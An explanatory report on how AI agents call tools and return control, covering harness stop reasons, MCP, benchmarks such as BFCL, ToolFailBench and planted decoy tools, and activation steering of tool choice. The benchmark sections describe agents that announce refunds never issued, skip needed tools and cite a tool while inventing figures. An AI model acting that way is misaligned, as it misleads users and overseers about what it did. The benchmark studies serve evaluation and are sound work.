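# How reliably AI agents choose tools and return control

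## What happens when a model calls a tool, and how does control return?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. On its own, a language model takes in text (and often images) and produces only text, so it cannot open a database or send a payment. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to ordinary software, called the harness, which gives the model a list of tools, runs the ones the model requests and returns each result. The model then either requests another tool or writes a reply and stops. Engineers call this cycle the agent loop. Customer-service bots, coding assistants and programs that operate a whole desktop all use some version of it.

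The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The model emits a structured request, outside code (the harness) carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model doesn't see the code behind a tool, only the description that a developer wrote and whatever the tool returns. A mistaken payment can therefore happen because the model requested the wrong thing or because the harness mishandled a correct request.

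### From definition to call

A tool definition has three main parts: a name, a description in plain language, and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool takes, their types and which of them the model must supply. An online shop might define its refund tool like this, in the common data format JSON:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pays money back to the customer's original payment method. Use only after checking the refund policy. Cannot be undone.",
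  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "US dollars"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The model receives the definition as text. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes an older format in which developers put the definitions into the prompt themselves. Anthropic's interface now does this for them. According to the company's *Define tools*, the interface builds a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own instructions. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same approach, with the definitions written in a syntax the model was trained on. The definitions take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can handle at once, and developers pay for them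 as input. They also provide most of the information the model has for choosing a tool, and Anthropic ranks detailed descriptions as the most important factor in how well tool use works.

A language model generates text in short pieces called tokens, and a tool call is a stretch of that text in an agreed format. In its system prompt, Anthropic tells the model that software will parse its output "with regular expressions", which match patterns of characters. Commercial interfaces hide this text and give the developer a structured object instead, but software for OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models shows the underlying format. The documentation of vllm-mlx's *harmony tool parser* lists three channels in these models' output: one for internal reasoning, one for tool calls addressed to a named function, and one for the reply to the user. Another library, kani, splits the raw text into messages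 by looking for closing markers, with separate markers for a call and for a return. At this level, the model calls a tool by writing a function's address and some arguments, and it returns control by writing a reply that ends with the return marker.

In Anthropic's interface, a parsed call is a `tool_use` block containing an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. The harness returns a `tool_result` block with the same identifier, so the model can match the result to the request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that this block goes in a message with the user role, so a database's output arrives in the same kind of message as the customer's own words. OpenAI's newer interface uses a `function_call` item and a `function_call_output` item, which share a `call_id`.

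### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that order 8841 never arrived and asks for a refund. The agent has three tools: `look_up_order`, `check_policy` and `issue_refund`. The harness starts the loop by sending the model the customer's message and the three tool definitions.

| Request | What the model emits | Stop reason | What the harness does next |
|---|---|---|---|
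| 1 | `look_up_order(order_id="8841")` | `tool_use` | Queries the database; returns "$64.00, shipped 20 days ago, no delivery scan" |
| 2 | `check_policy(reason="not delivered", days=20)` | `tool_use` | Returns "Full refund after 14 days without a delivery scan" |
| 3 | `issue_refund(order_id="8841", amount=64.00)` | `tool_use` | Pays the money; returns "Refund R-207 created" |
| 4 | A reply that confirms the refund of $64.00 | `end_turn` | Shows the reply to the customer and leaves the loop |

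The stop reason is a field in the response that records why the model stopped generating, and the harness uses it to decide what to do next. Each request includes the earlier messages, so the fourth contains the complaint, the model's three calls and their results. According to *Agent Loop*, the guide to another agent framework, Strands Agents, this accumulation makes multi-step work possible. The record of such a run from first message to last is called its trajectory.

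Only the third call changes anything in the world. Calls that pay, send or delete are commit actions, and the last chance to stop one is after the model requests it but before the harness executes it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a ready-made harness, the Agent SDK, in which developers can approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest. When the harness denies a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

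A developer can also give the model fewer chances to make mistakes. If the shop's software already has the order number, OpenAI advises leaving that argument out of the refund function and letting the code fill it in. The model then can't enter the wrong order number, though it can still issue a refund it shouldn't.

Failed calls follow the same loop. If the database is down, the harness returns the error message as the result and flags it as an error, and the model reads it like any other result. If the model leaves out a required argument, the harness can return an error that names it. Anthropic writes that Claude will correct and retry an invalid call two or three times before apologising to the user.

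### Stop reasons, and what a harness does with them

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values.

| Stop reason | What happened | What the harness must do |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model completed its response | Use the response |
| `tool_use` | The model requested one or more tools | Run them and return the results |
| `max_tokens` | The response hit the length cap that the developer set | Raise the cap, or ask the model to continue |
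| `stop_sequence` | The model wrote a string that the developer had chosen as a stopping point | Check which string it was |
| `pause_turn` | A loop on Anthropic's own servers hit its iteration limit | Send the response back so that the model can continue |
| `refusal` | The model declined to respond | Read the attached details; retry on another model |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The response filled the context window | Treat the response as cut off |

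The simplest harness repeats the cycle while the stop reason is `tool_use` and treats a response with any other stop reason as the final answer. That works for the refund in the table. It fails if, in the third response, the model announces the refund, starts the tool call and reaches the length cap partway through the arguments. The stop reason is then `max_tokens`, so the loop exits and the customer reads that a refund is on its way when none has been issued.

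When a response is truncated, Anthropic's remedy is to check whether the last block is an unfinished tool call and, if so, to repeat the request with a higher output limit. Running the unfinished call could be worse than dropping it. If the arguments break off after the first digit of 64.00 and the parser adds the missing bracket, the call might refund $6 instead of $64. Strands Agents instead ends the loop with an error, on the grounds that the model cannot continue from a partial response. The developer loses the run but can see from the error that the response was cut off.

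`pause_turn` occurs only with server tools such as web search, which Anthropic runs on its own machines. Anthropic runs these tools in a loop, by default for up to ten iterations per request. When the loop reaches that limit, the harness must send the unfinished response back unchanged, with the same tools and no new user message. If the harness treats the pause as the end, it delivers incomplete research. If the tools used a container, a temporary workspace for code and files, the harness must also send the container's identifier or lose the files.

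A model can request a server tool, such as search, and one of the developer's tools in the same response. Anthropic then waits to run the server tool until the harness has returned the result from the developer's tool. If the harness adds text after that result, the request fails, because the text would end the model's turn before the server tool has run.

Refusals are easy to miss because they arrive with HTTP 200, the standard success code, so monitoring that watches only for failed requests misses them. Errors such as an exceeded rate limit or a server fault come back as failed requests and carry no stop reason. A response with the stop reason `end_turn` can also be empty, which is part of the problem of agents that stop early.

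The context window fills up mostly in long runs, because every call and result adds to the history. The Agent SDK tries to avoid reaching the limit by replacing older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. If the shop's maximum refund appeared only in the opening message, the agent could lose it midway. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request.

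OpenAI spreads the same information over several fields. A tool call appears as an item in the response's output, so the harness searches the output for calls. If a response stops early, OpenAI gives one of four reasons: the output-token limit, a message limit, the content filter, or "steered". "Steered" means that new input arrived while the model was responding and that the response stopped at a safe boundary. The server can then start another response with the new input. Anthropic's seven values include nothing like it. OpenAI reports failures in a separate error field.

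### How a run ends

A stop reason applies to one response, so it doesn't always show the shop why the whole run ended. If the customer has two missing orders, the agent should ask which one to refund. That question ends the turn with `end_turn`, just as a completed refund does. An explanation that shop policy rules out a refund also ends with `end_turn`, because the `refusal` value comes from safety classifiers, not from the agent's reading of the policy. The harness can't distinguish these three outcomes unless something reads the text.

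One way around this is to have the model ask questions through a tool. The Agent SDK's loop ends at the first response without a tool call, even if that response contains a question. But if the model asks through the SDK's `AskUserQuestion` tool, the harness can recognise the question and answer it without leaving the loop. Developers can block this tool, sometimes without meaning to. In `dontAsk`, a permission mode for unattended agents, the SDK denies `AskUserQuestion` even if the developer has allowed it.

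Other runs end when they reach a limit set in the harness. The SDK can cap the number of turns and the money spent, but does neither by default. The turn cap counts only turns with tool calls. With a cap of two, the refund agent would look up the order, check the policy and stop before paying the refund. The SDK labels such a run `error_max_turns` and returns no final text, so a developer who plans to forward the agent's reply to the customer has to check the label first.

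Some runs also end because a user presses a stop button, a connection drops or a timer expires. Strands Agents separates cancellation, which ends the run for good, from an interrupt, which pauses it for human input and lets it resume. On cancellation, it skips the calls that have not started and records an error result for each, which keeps the message history valid. In the TypeScript version, a tool already in progress runs to completion unless its author wrote it to watch for the cancellation signal, so a customer who presses stop while `issue_refund` is running may still get the refund. OpenAI allows cancellation only for responses that the developer started in background mode.

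### Forcing, forbidding and batching calls

By default the model decides whether to call a tool, but developers can change this with the `tool_choice` setting. In Anthropic's interface, `auto` lets the model decide, `any` requires it to call a tool of its choice, `tool` requires a specific tool, and `none` forbids calls. OpenAI's equivalents are `auto`, `required`, a named function and `none`. OpenAI also accepts a list of allowed tools, which narrows the choice for one request without changing the tool definitions the developer sends.

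When a developer forces a tool call, Anthropic writes the beginning of the model's response, so the model makes the call without explaining or reasoning first. If a shop forced `issue_refund`, the model would call it for every message, even a question about opening hours. Several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, no longer accept forced calls and return an error. For these models, Anthropic recommends `auto`, with schema enforcement when the arguments must fit a fixed structure. Developers can still forbid a call or influence the model's choice through the prompt.

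A model may also request several tools in one response. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* leaves the order of execution to the harness, which must return one result per call, all in a single message. A history with results in separate messages makes the model less likely to make parallel calls later. Running calls at the same time reduces waiting when they are independent and only read data. Had the customer named two missing orders, the agent could have looked up both at once. But if the model requested `check_policy` and `issue_refund` together, it would commit to the payment before reading the policy. The Agent SDK runs tools that modify state one after another, but the payment would still go through after the check ran, even if the policy prohibited it. Developers who want the model to decide again after every result can turn off parallel calls in both companies' interfaces.

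### The Model Context Protocol

So far the shop has written its own tools, but many agents use tools that someone else wrote and hosts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering them. Its main development kits together get close to half a billion downloads a month, by the project's own count in Model Context Protocol (2026).

MCP adds a server that holds the tools. A client in the harness communicates with the server on the model's behalf. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first sends a `tools/list` request and receives the tool definitions. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the name and arguments, then passes the result to the model. Tool names only have to be unique within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. The standard recommends that clients tell such tools apart, for example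 with a prefix.

The July 2026 version dropped protocol-level sessions, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to link one call to the next. If a shopping-cart tool has to find the same cart again, it returns an identifier, which the model must copy into later calls. This makes the link between calls visible to the model but also adds another argument that the model has to get right.

The same version lets a tool request input during a call. The server responds that it needs something, such as a confirmation or a missing detail, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. A refund server could use this to require the customer's consent even when the model didn't ask for it. The specification also says that a person "should" always be able to deny a call, but this is only a recommendation, so an application can comply with the standard without offering that option.

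### A mouse click is a tool call

Agents that operate a desktop call tools in the same way. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes 17 tools, such as `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type` and `scroll`. To click, the model emits a `tool_use` block named `left_click` whose argument is a pair of coordinates, for example `[512, 742]`, measured in pixels of the last full screenshot. The harness moves a real or virtual pointer there, clicks, and returns a short acknowledgement. The next screenshot shows the model what the click did. According to Anthropic, Claude calls tools like these more reliably than a developer's own equivalents because the company trained it on thousands of successful runs with their exact definitions.

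The model often sends a short batch of calls, such as clicking a search box, typing a phrase and taking a screenshot. The harness has to run them in order and stop at the first failure, because the typed text goes wherever the click put the cursor. Anthropic warns that a batch can complete a multi-step action in a single turn, so any human confirmation has to come before each call rather than once per response.

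If the model requests a refund by calling `issue_refund`, a rule in the shop's harness can catch the call by name. If the model clicks the "Refund" button on the shop's web page instead, the harness receives `left_click` with two coordinates. Opening a menu uses the same call, so a rule can't identify the refund by the call's name.

### What the model decides at each step

Each time the harness passes it the conversation, the model decides whether to call a tool, unless a setting has already determined this. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that under `auto`, Claude calls a tool when the request matches what the tool's description offers and the answer is not already in the conversation. It replies directly to conversational remarks and questions about stable knowledge. If the model calls a tool, it chooses the tool and its arguments. After each result, it decides whether to continue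 or stop.

The refund can go wrong at any of these points. The agent might promise a refund without calling anything, or call `issue_refund` without first calling `check_policy`. It might refund $46 instead of $64, or stop after the policy check and say that everything is settled. A schema can catch an amount that isn't a number, but it would accept both $46 and $64. The final message comes back with `end_turn` whether or not the agent has issued the refund.

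## Which mistakes do models make in choosing tools, and how often?

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) compared 27 papers on agent failures and found that groups working separately had come up with overlapping categories. One of their lists, ToolScan, has seven types of tool-use mistake: missing calls, repeated calls, invented function names, badly formatted output, and arguments with the wrong name, type or value. The table below adds needless calls and mistakes made after a tool returns its result. It lists mistakes in the order they would occur in a run, with examples from the shop's refund agent. In the examples, the shop owes the customer $64 for order 8841.

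| Error | What the refund agent does |
|---|---|
| Tool skip | Tells the customer that the refund is on its way without calling `issue_refund` |
| Over-calling | Calls `look_up_order` when the customer has only said thank you |
| Wrong tool | Calls `check_policy` to find out when the order shipped |
| Invented tool | Calls `cancel_order`, which the shop never defined |
| Wrong or invented argument | Refunds $46, or makes up an order number when the customer gave none |
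| Ignored result | Reads that refunds open after 14 days and tells the customer 30 |
| Fabricated output | Promises the money by Friday, though no tool returned a date |

Calling a tool that doesn't exist is much easier to catch than announcing a refund and never paying it, because only the first mistake produces an error.

### How BFCL checks a call

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the University of California, Berkeley, is the standard test of tool calling. In a simple item, the model receives a request and one or more function definitions. Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces an example in which the user asks for the probability of getting exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a loaded die that lands on six 60% of the time. The reference answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

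BFCL's default check compares the model's function call with a reference without running the function. It parses the model's output into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments and their values, and compares each part. The name must match, apart from small differences such as an underscore in place of a dot. The call must include every required argument and none from outside the schema. The check also compares values and their types, although a whole number passes where the schema calls for a decimal. If the reference refund is 64.00, an amount of 64 would pass, but 46 would fail, as would a correct amount with an extra `reason` argument.

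Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, adopted this method because it scales to thousands of functions. However, it counts every mismatch the same, whether or not the mismatch would cost the shop money.

Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, announced the current version, V4, in July 2025. V2 added functions and prompts from outside contributors, and V3 added multi-turn conversations. According to Salesforce, V4 added web search, memory and tests of sensitivity to format. Researchers still used V4 in autumn 2026. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), for instance, ran V4's multi-turn items with version 2026.3.23 of the evaluation package.

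According to the documentation of EvalScope, a tool that runs many benchmarks, web search and memory together make up 40% of V4's overall score, and multi-turn conversations make up 30%. Single-turn calls on curated prompts, single-turn calls on real users' prompts, and a "hallucination" category make up 10% each. Picking the right function for a single request therefore accounts for only a fifth of the score.

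### Testing whether a model can hold back

The hallucination category gives the model a request and only irrelevant tools, and the model passes if it makes no call. EvalScope counts 1,124 such items among V4's 5,106.

An irrelevance score means little unless the same model also makes calls when it should, because a model can pass these items by being unable to call tools at all. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), Minerva-7B and Moonlight-16B struggled with even simple calls but got almost perfect hallucination scores. Training a model to call tools can also lower its irrelevance score. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a small model's multi-turn score rose from 21.9% to 26.6% after fine-tuning, while its irrelevance score on curated prompts fell from 88.8% to 75.0%.

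BFCL's multi-turn part also tests restraint, using 800 conversations in four sets of 200. One set gives the model everything it needs, and another does the same with a much longer context. In the missing-function set, the tool needed for the user's request is absent from the list. The harness announces the tool on the next turn, and the agent should call it then (*Critical-State RL*, 2026). In the shop, a customer would request a refund before `issue_refund` was available. In the missing-parameter set, the tool is available, but the user leaves out a required value, such as the order number, and supplies it a turn later.

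The official scoring skips the turn on which the model should not call a tool. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, traced this to the reference answer, which is empty for that turn and leaves the scorer nothing to compare. If the model guesses, the call still runs, and the changes it makes can cause the model to fail the item later. If the model asks a question, it gets no credit, and asking another on the next turn can cause it to fail the item because the scripted user never answers. The benchmark's developers added a check of this turn but removed it eight days later.

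Liu and Han built their own measure from BFCL's items. They paired 223 incomplete requests with complete versions and recorded whether the model attempted a call that changes something, such as placing an order. GPT-5.4 attempted the call on 83.4% of the complete requests and did not attempt it on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. Its average of these two rates was the highest of the seven models. On the same incomplete items, it ranked sixth by BFCL's official score, with 32.7%. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest official score, 58.7%, but avoided the call on only 56.5% of the incomplete requests.

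When Liu and Han added a line telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking, its official BFCL multi-turn score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the set, but its decisions didn't detectably improve. That score is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will ask for missing information.

### BFCL scores in 2026

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026 on 309 of V4's single-turn items. With ordinary JSON calls, scores ranged from 66.7% for GPT-5-nano to 86.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models didn't consistently score higher.

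| Model | Single-turn score (JSON calls) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% |

The margins of error are four to five points, so the Claude models are level. GPT-5.6-Sol trails GPT-4o by too much for the margins to explain, but it probably isn't worse at recognising the right function. When Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol write its calls as Python code, its score rose to 82.8%, so at least some of the lost points seem to come from the format of the calls.

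Other recorded mistakes come from faulty scoring. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from BFCL V4 and three other tool benchmarks, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). Some agents had completed the task by a route that the reference didn't allow, and some reference answers were wrong. Liu and Han verified 31 bad answer keys in BFCL's multi-turn part alone. With this much scoring error, a gap of a few points between two models that score in the 80s isn't good evidence of a difference in skill.

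Multi-turn scores are lower and vary more. On the complete versions of Liu and Han's matched items, official scores ranged from 25.8% for Gemma-4-E4B to 77.5% for Qwen3.6-27B. In *PROOF-Gen* (2026), two small models did worst on missing functions. Gemma 4 E4B passed none of the 60 test items and Qwen3-4B passed 11.7%. Further training raised these scores to 15.6% and 31.7%. A turn fails if the reference contains a call and the model makes none, even if the model's written reply was sensible.

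### Omitted, extra and invented tools

A pass rate doesn't show which mistakes a model made. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) breaks down the errors that 24 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, made on 1,750 tasks. The tasks came from a dataset of 17,540 in 29 languages, built on 3,571 real web services. The figures below are shares of each model's errors, so they show which kinds of mistake were most common, but not how often the model made mistakes.

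| Model | Omitted tool | Invented tool | Extra tool | Wrong argument value | Missing argument | Extra argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 47.2% | 3.1% | 53.7% | 21.2% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.8% | 22.1% | 9.1% | 54.7% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 85.6% | 0% | 14.4% | 47.3% | 35.1% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.2% | 0.4% | 19.4% | 57.7% | 24.4% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.0% | 43.6% | 4.4% | 46.7% | 22.8% | 30.5% |

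The first three columns break down the errors in selecting tools, and the other three break down the errors in arguments. Omitting tools was the most common selection error in all 24 models. The share of invented tools varied widely, and a model with a high share can still be reliable. Nearly half of GPT-4o's selection errors were invented tools, yet it had the best selection score of the group, 89.0 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both omitted and surplus tools. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, because Zhang and Zhu used it to write the users' requests and some of the candidate reference answers.

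Among argument errors, the largest group in 19 of the 24 models was wrong values, which a schema check often misses.

### ToolFailBench: skipping the tool or ignoring its answer

A model can also call the right tool correctly and then fail to use the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) distinguishes this mistake from skipping the tool. It has 1,000 tasks, divided equally among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, with nine tools for each field.

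In 750 of the tasks, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model is likely to remember. For example, a model might remember a company's share price as about $180, while the tool returns $312. If the model answers $180, it either skipped the tool or ignored its result, and the record of the run shows which. The other 250 tasks are controls, in which the model has the same tools but should answer without them.

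The model sees the question and decides whether to call a tool. If it makes a valid call, the harness returns the planted value and blocks further calls, and the model writes its answer. A set of fixed rules and two other language models then label the run by majority vote. A run on one of the 750 tasks counts as clean if the model calls the expected tool and uses the returned data without inventing details.

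This table shows 11 of the 19 models in Soni's main comparison. The last column gives needless calls as a share of the controls.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored result | Fabricated output | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
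| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.5% | 18.9% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0% | 26.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Grok-4.3 had the highest clean-use rate, 86.33%, though its lead over the next two models is within or close to the margin of error. Eighteen of the 19 models skipped the tool more often than they ignored its result. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which ignored the result about 38% of the time when it called the tool.

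The skip rates are probably higher than they would be in a shop. Soni chose questions that a model might try to answer from memory, but a model can't answer a question about order 8841 that way. The skip label also covers runs in which the model tried to call a tool but produced no valid call.

Two other models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid calls on the 750 tasks. Some of their answers still named a tool as the source and gave plausible figures, so a user would have trouble telling them from answers based on a real lookup. Soni left both models out of the main comparison, partly because the software that reads the calls may have caused mistral-7b's failures.

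On the controls, Llama-3.1-70B answered only 8.9% correctly without a tool, against 98.0% for Qwen2.5-72B. Size can't explain the gap, since the two models are almost equally large. The 70B Llama ignored results almost two thirds less often than the 8B, but its rate of needless calls was still 77.7%. Soni attributes the needless calls to the model family and its training. The test doesn't show what happens inside the model when it makes the choice.

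### When a model should doubt its tools

ToolFailBench always treats the tool's result as correct. This is reasonable for share prices, which keep changing after a model's training ends, but harder to defend for stable facts. If a drug database returned a maximum dose ten times higher than the one in every textbook, a careful agent would report the figure, point out the conflict and check another source. Soni's harness prevents that check because it allows no calls after the first result. An answer that withheld the returned dose as implausible would count as ignoring the result under the fixed rules, while one that gave it with a warning should pass.

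In early trials for *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026), the tools returned obvious placeholder data. The stronger models rightly distrusted the data and stopped instead of making up an answer, which lowered their success rates. Anand and Chattaraj had not planned to test this, and they switched to realistic data so that every model would work through the tasks.

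Most of the ignored results in ToolFailBench don't look like this kind of caution. Among the 17 models that rarely made needless calls, the median rate of ignored results, by the fixed rules, was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. The finance tasks involve share prices and company valuations, where there is the least reason to trust a model's memory over a tool's result. The comparison is rough because the labels agreed least in finance, and Soni warns that the rate in each field also depends on how readily a model recalls the competing values.

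Soni ran the models at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token. One run per task gives an average across tasks, but it can't show whether a model that skipped a tool once would skip it again. Soni reran one model, QwQ-32B, at a higher temperature, and its clean-use rate by the fixed rules barely changed, from 75.5% to 75.6%, though individual tasks could still have switched between pass and fail. Even at a temperature of 0.001, models in *CAREFUL-Bench* varied between runs because the server processed requests in batches, and long reasoning amplified the differences. Researchers usually measure this variation by repeating runs.

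Because ToolFailBench is a single-turn test, it also doesn't measure what an agent does after a mistake. The refund agent might look up the wrong order, notice that the name doesn't match and look again. Or it might run the policy check on the wrong order and pay the wrong customer.

### Planted decoys

Anand and Chattaraj studied how models choose when several tools look suitable. They added decoys, which they call canary tools, to a set of 12 ordinary tools for weather, mathematics, files, search and databases. Each decoy copies a real tool but has one flaw. They gave each of eight models 120 tasks with no decoys, with decoys selected for the task, and with all six types of decoy at once. They repeated everything with three orderings of the tools, for a total of 8,640 runs.

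The table gives the share of tasks in which a model called a decoy of each type at least once, when the decoys were selected for the task. The "hosted" column averages six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Decoy | Its flaw | Hosted | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | The description exaggerates its powers | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Prerequisite blindness | It needs a login that the description omits | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
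| Granularity trap | It handles one fixed case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Semantic decoy | It returns old, stored data, as its description states | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Temporal decoy | It carries an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Parameter trap | It requires something the agent lacks, such as an access key | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

Anand and Chattaraj also measured what share of each model's tool use went to decoys, averaged over tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share, 1.0%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.4%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (4.1%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.9%), GPT-5.2 (17.8%), Qwen3-8B (29.1%), GPT-4.1 (31.1%) and Llama 3.1 8B (37.8%). A higher price tier didn't guarantee better choices, since Gemini 2.5 Pro used decoys slightly more than the cheaper Flash. With only two models from each company, the study can't separate the effect of price tier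 from that of company training.

GPT-4.1's typical mistake was to convert 5 miles to kilometres with `advanced_convert_units`, a decoy described as having "research-grade" accuracy, when the ordinary converter would have been enough. It is debatable whether this is a reasoning error, since nothing in the description shows that the accuracy claim is false. A decoy with a hidden login requirement is just as hard to detect in advance. One of Claude Opus 4.8's recorded mistakes was to use `get_forecast_mumbai` for a five-day forecast for Mumbai, which many people would consider sensible. Decoys with a visible flaw, such as an outdated year in the name, are a fairer test, and the hosted models almost never chose them.

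Strong models might have avoided decoys merely by recognising suspicious phrases. To test this, Anand and Chattaraj toned down the wording and ran another 2,880 tasks. The average decoy share of the three top-tier models hardly changed, from 7.9% to 7.5%. GPT-4.1 called the tools with exaggerated descriptions less often, in 49.2% of tasks instead of 57.9%. Toning down the claims made them less attractive as well as less suspicious, so the test only partly settles whether strong models relied on suspicious phrases.

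Adding all six decoys to every task lowered the share for five of the six hosted models. Qwen3-8B's share rose from 29.1% to 71.5%, as it began calling decoys repeatedly.

Models can recover from a bad choice. Opus 4.8 went on to call a correct tool in 82% of the tasks where it had called a decoy, though there were only 11 such tasks. GPT-4.1 did so in 34% of 155 tasks and Llama 3.1 8B in 18% of 162. Across all models, runs that recovered succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 16% for runs that didn't. Because the tools returned made-up data, success means the agent completed the procedure, not that its answer was correct.

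### Which errors have become rare

Stronger models now rarely call a tool for a question that plainly doesn't need one. In ToolFailBench, 17 of the 19 models did so on at most 1.6% of the controls. Fabricated output was also uncommon, at 2.4% or less in every model. Invented tool names seem to have become rare too. Across seven models, Liu and Han discarded only eight calls to functions that appeared in none of the items. Albayaydh and colleagues also list single-turn tool selection as an area of substantial progress.

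Models still often skip a needed tool when they have a plausible answer in memory. Grok-4.3 did this in about one in eight tasks, and most of the other models did it more often. Models also drop calls when a request needs very many at once. Patel and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 began to do this somewhere above 70 calls.

Models also act when they should wait for missing information. GPT-5.4 attempted a call that would change something on 22% of Liu and Han's incomplete requests, and Qwen3.6-27B did so on 43.5%. In the shop, a model could try to issue a refund using an order number the customer never gave.

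## How does the choice of a tool form inside the model?

When the refund agent calls `check_policy` instead of `look_up_order` to find out when an order shipped, the trajectory records the mistake but not its cause. The model may have misread the request, overlooked the definition of `look_up_order`, or handled both correctly and still written the wrong name. Researchers can investigate the cause in open models, which anyone can download and inspect while they run.

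A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer updates. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers per token. At each layer, attention assigns a weight to each earlier token and uses those weights to mix information from the earlier tokens into the current token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the last token into an output score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. If the text so far ends in `{"tool": "`, the highest-scoring token is the most likely start of the tool's name.

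### Tool vectors

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied the hidden state just before the model writes the name. Their main test used 15 made-up tools, such as `get_weather`, `send_email` and `book_flight`. With `h` as the hidden state for a new request, the method is:

```
vector(tool)    = average of h over a few example requests for that tool
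predicted tool  = the tool whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to h
steered h       = h + α × (vector(target tool) − vector(current tool))
```

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, however large the numbers are. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the shop, a developer could average the hidden states for "Where is my parcel?" and "Has my order shipped?" to get a vector for `look_up_order`. A new request whose hidden state points the same way probably needs that tool. To make the model call `issue_refund` instead, the developer would subtract the `look_up_order` vector from the `issue_refund` vector and add the result to the hidden state.

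The number α sets the strength of the push. At 0.5, a request that sat exactly on the current tool's vector would move halfway to the target's. Calls also start to switch at roughly this value. In a lenient test that checked only the start of the tool's name, the eight main models switched on 0–50% of pairs at 0.5 and on 85–100% at 0.7. The call flips in a single step, even though the similarities change gradually as α rises.

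For their main result, Wu and colleagues set α to 0.7, computed the steering vectors without the test requests, and counted a switch only when the model gave the target tool's full name. Steering switched the call on 56% of 210 tool pairs in Gemma 3 4B and on up to 78% in the larger models. Without steering, the eight models named the target on at most three of the 210 pairs.

Many of the misses occur because the two tools' names begin with the same word. A single edit at the last layer affects only the first token of the name, and four of the 15 tools have names that start with `get`. On function lists from BFCL, the Berkeley benchmark, steering switched 38 to 70 of 93 calls when the two names began with different words, but none of 116 when they began with the same word.

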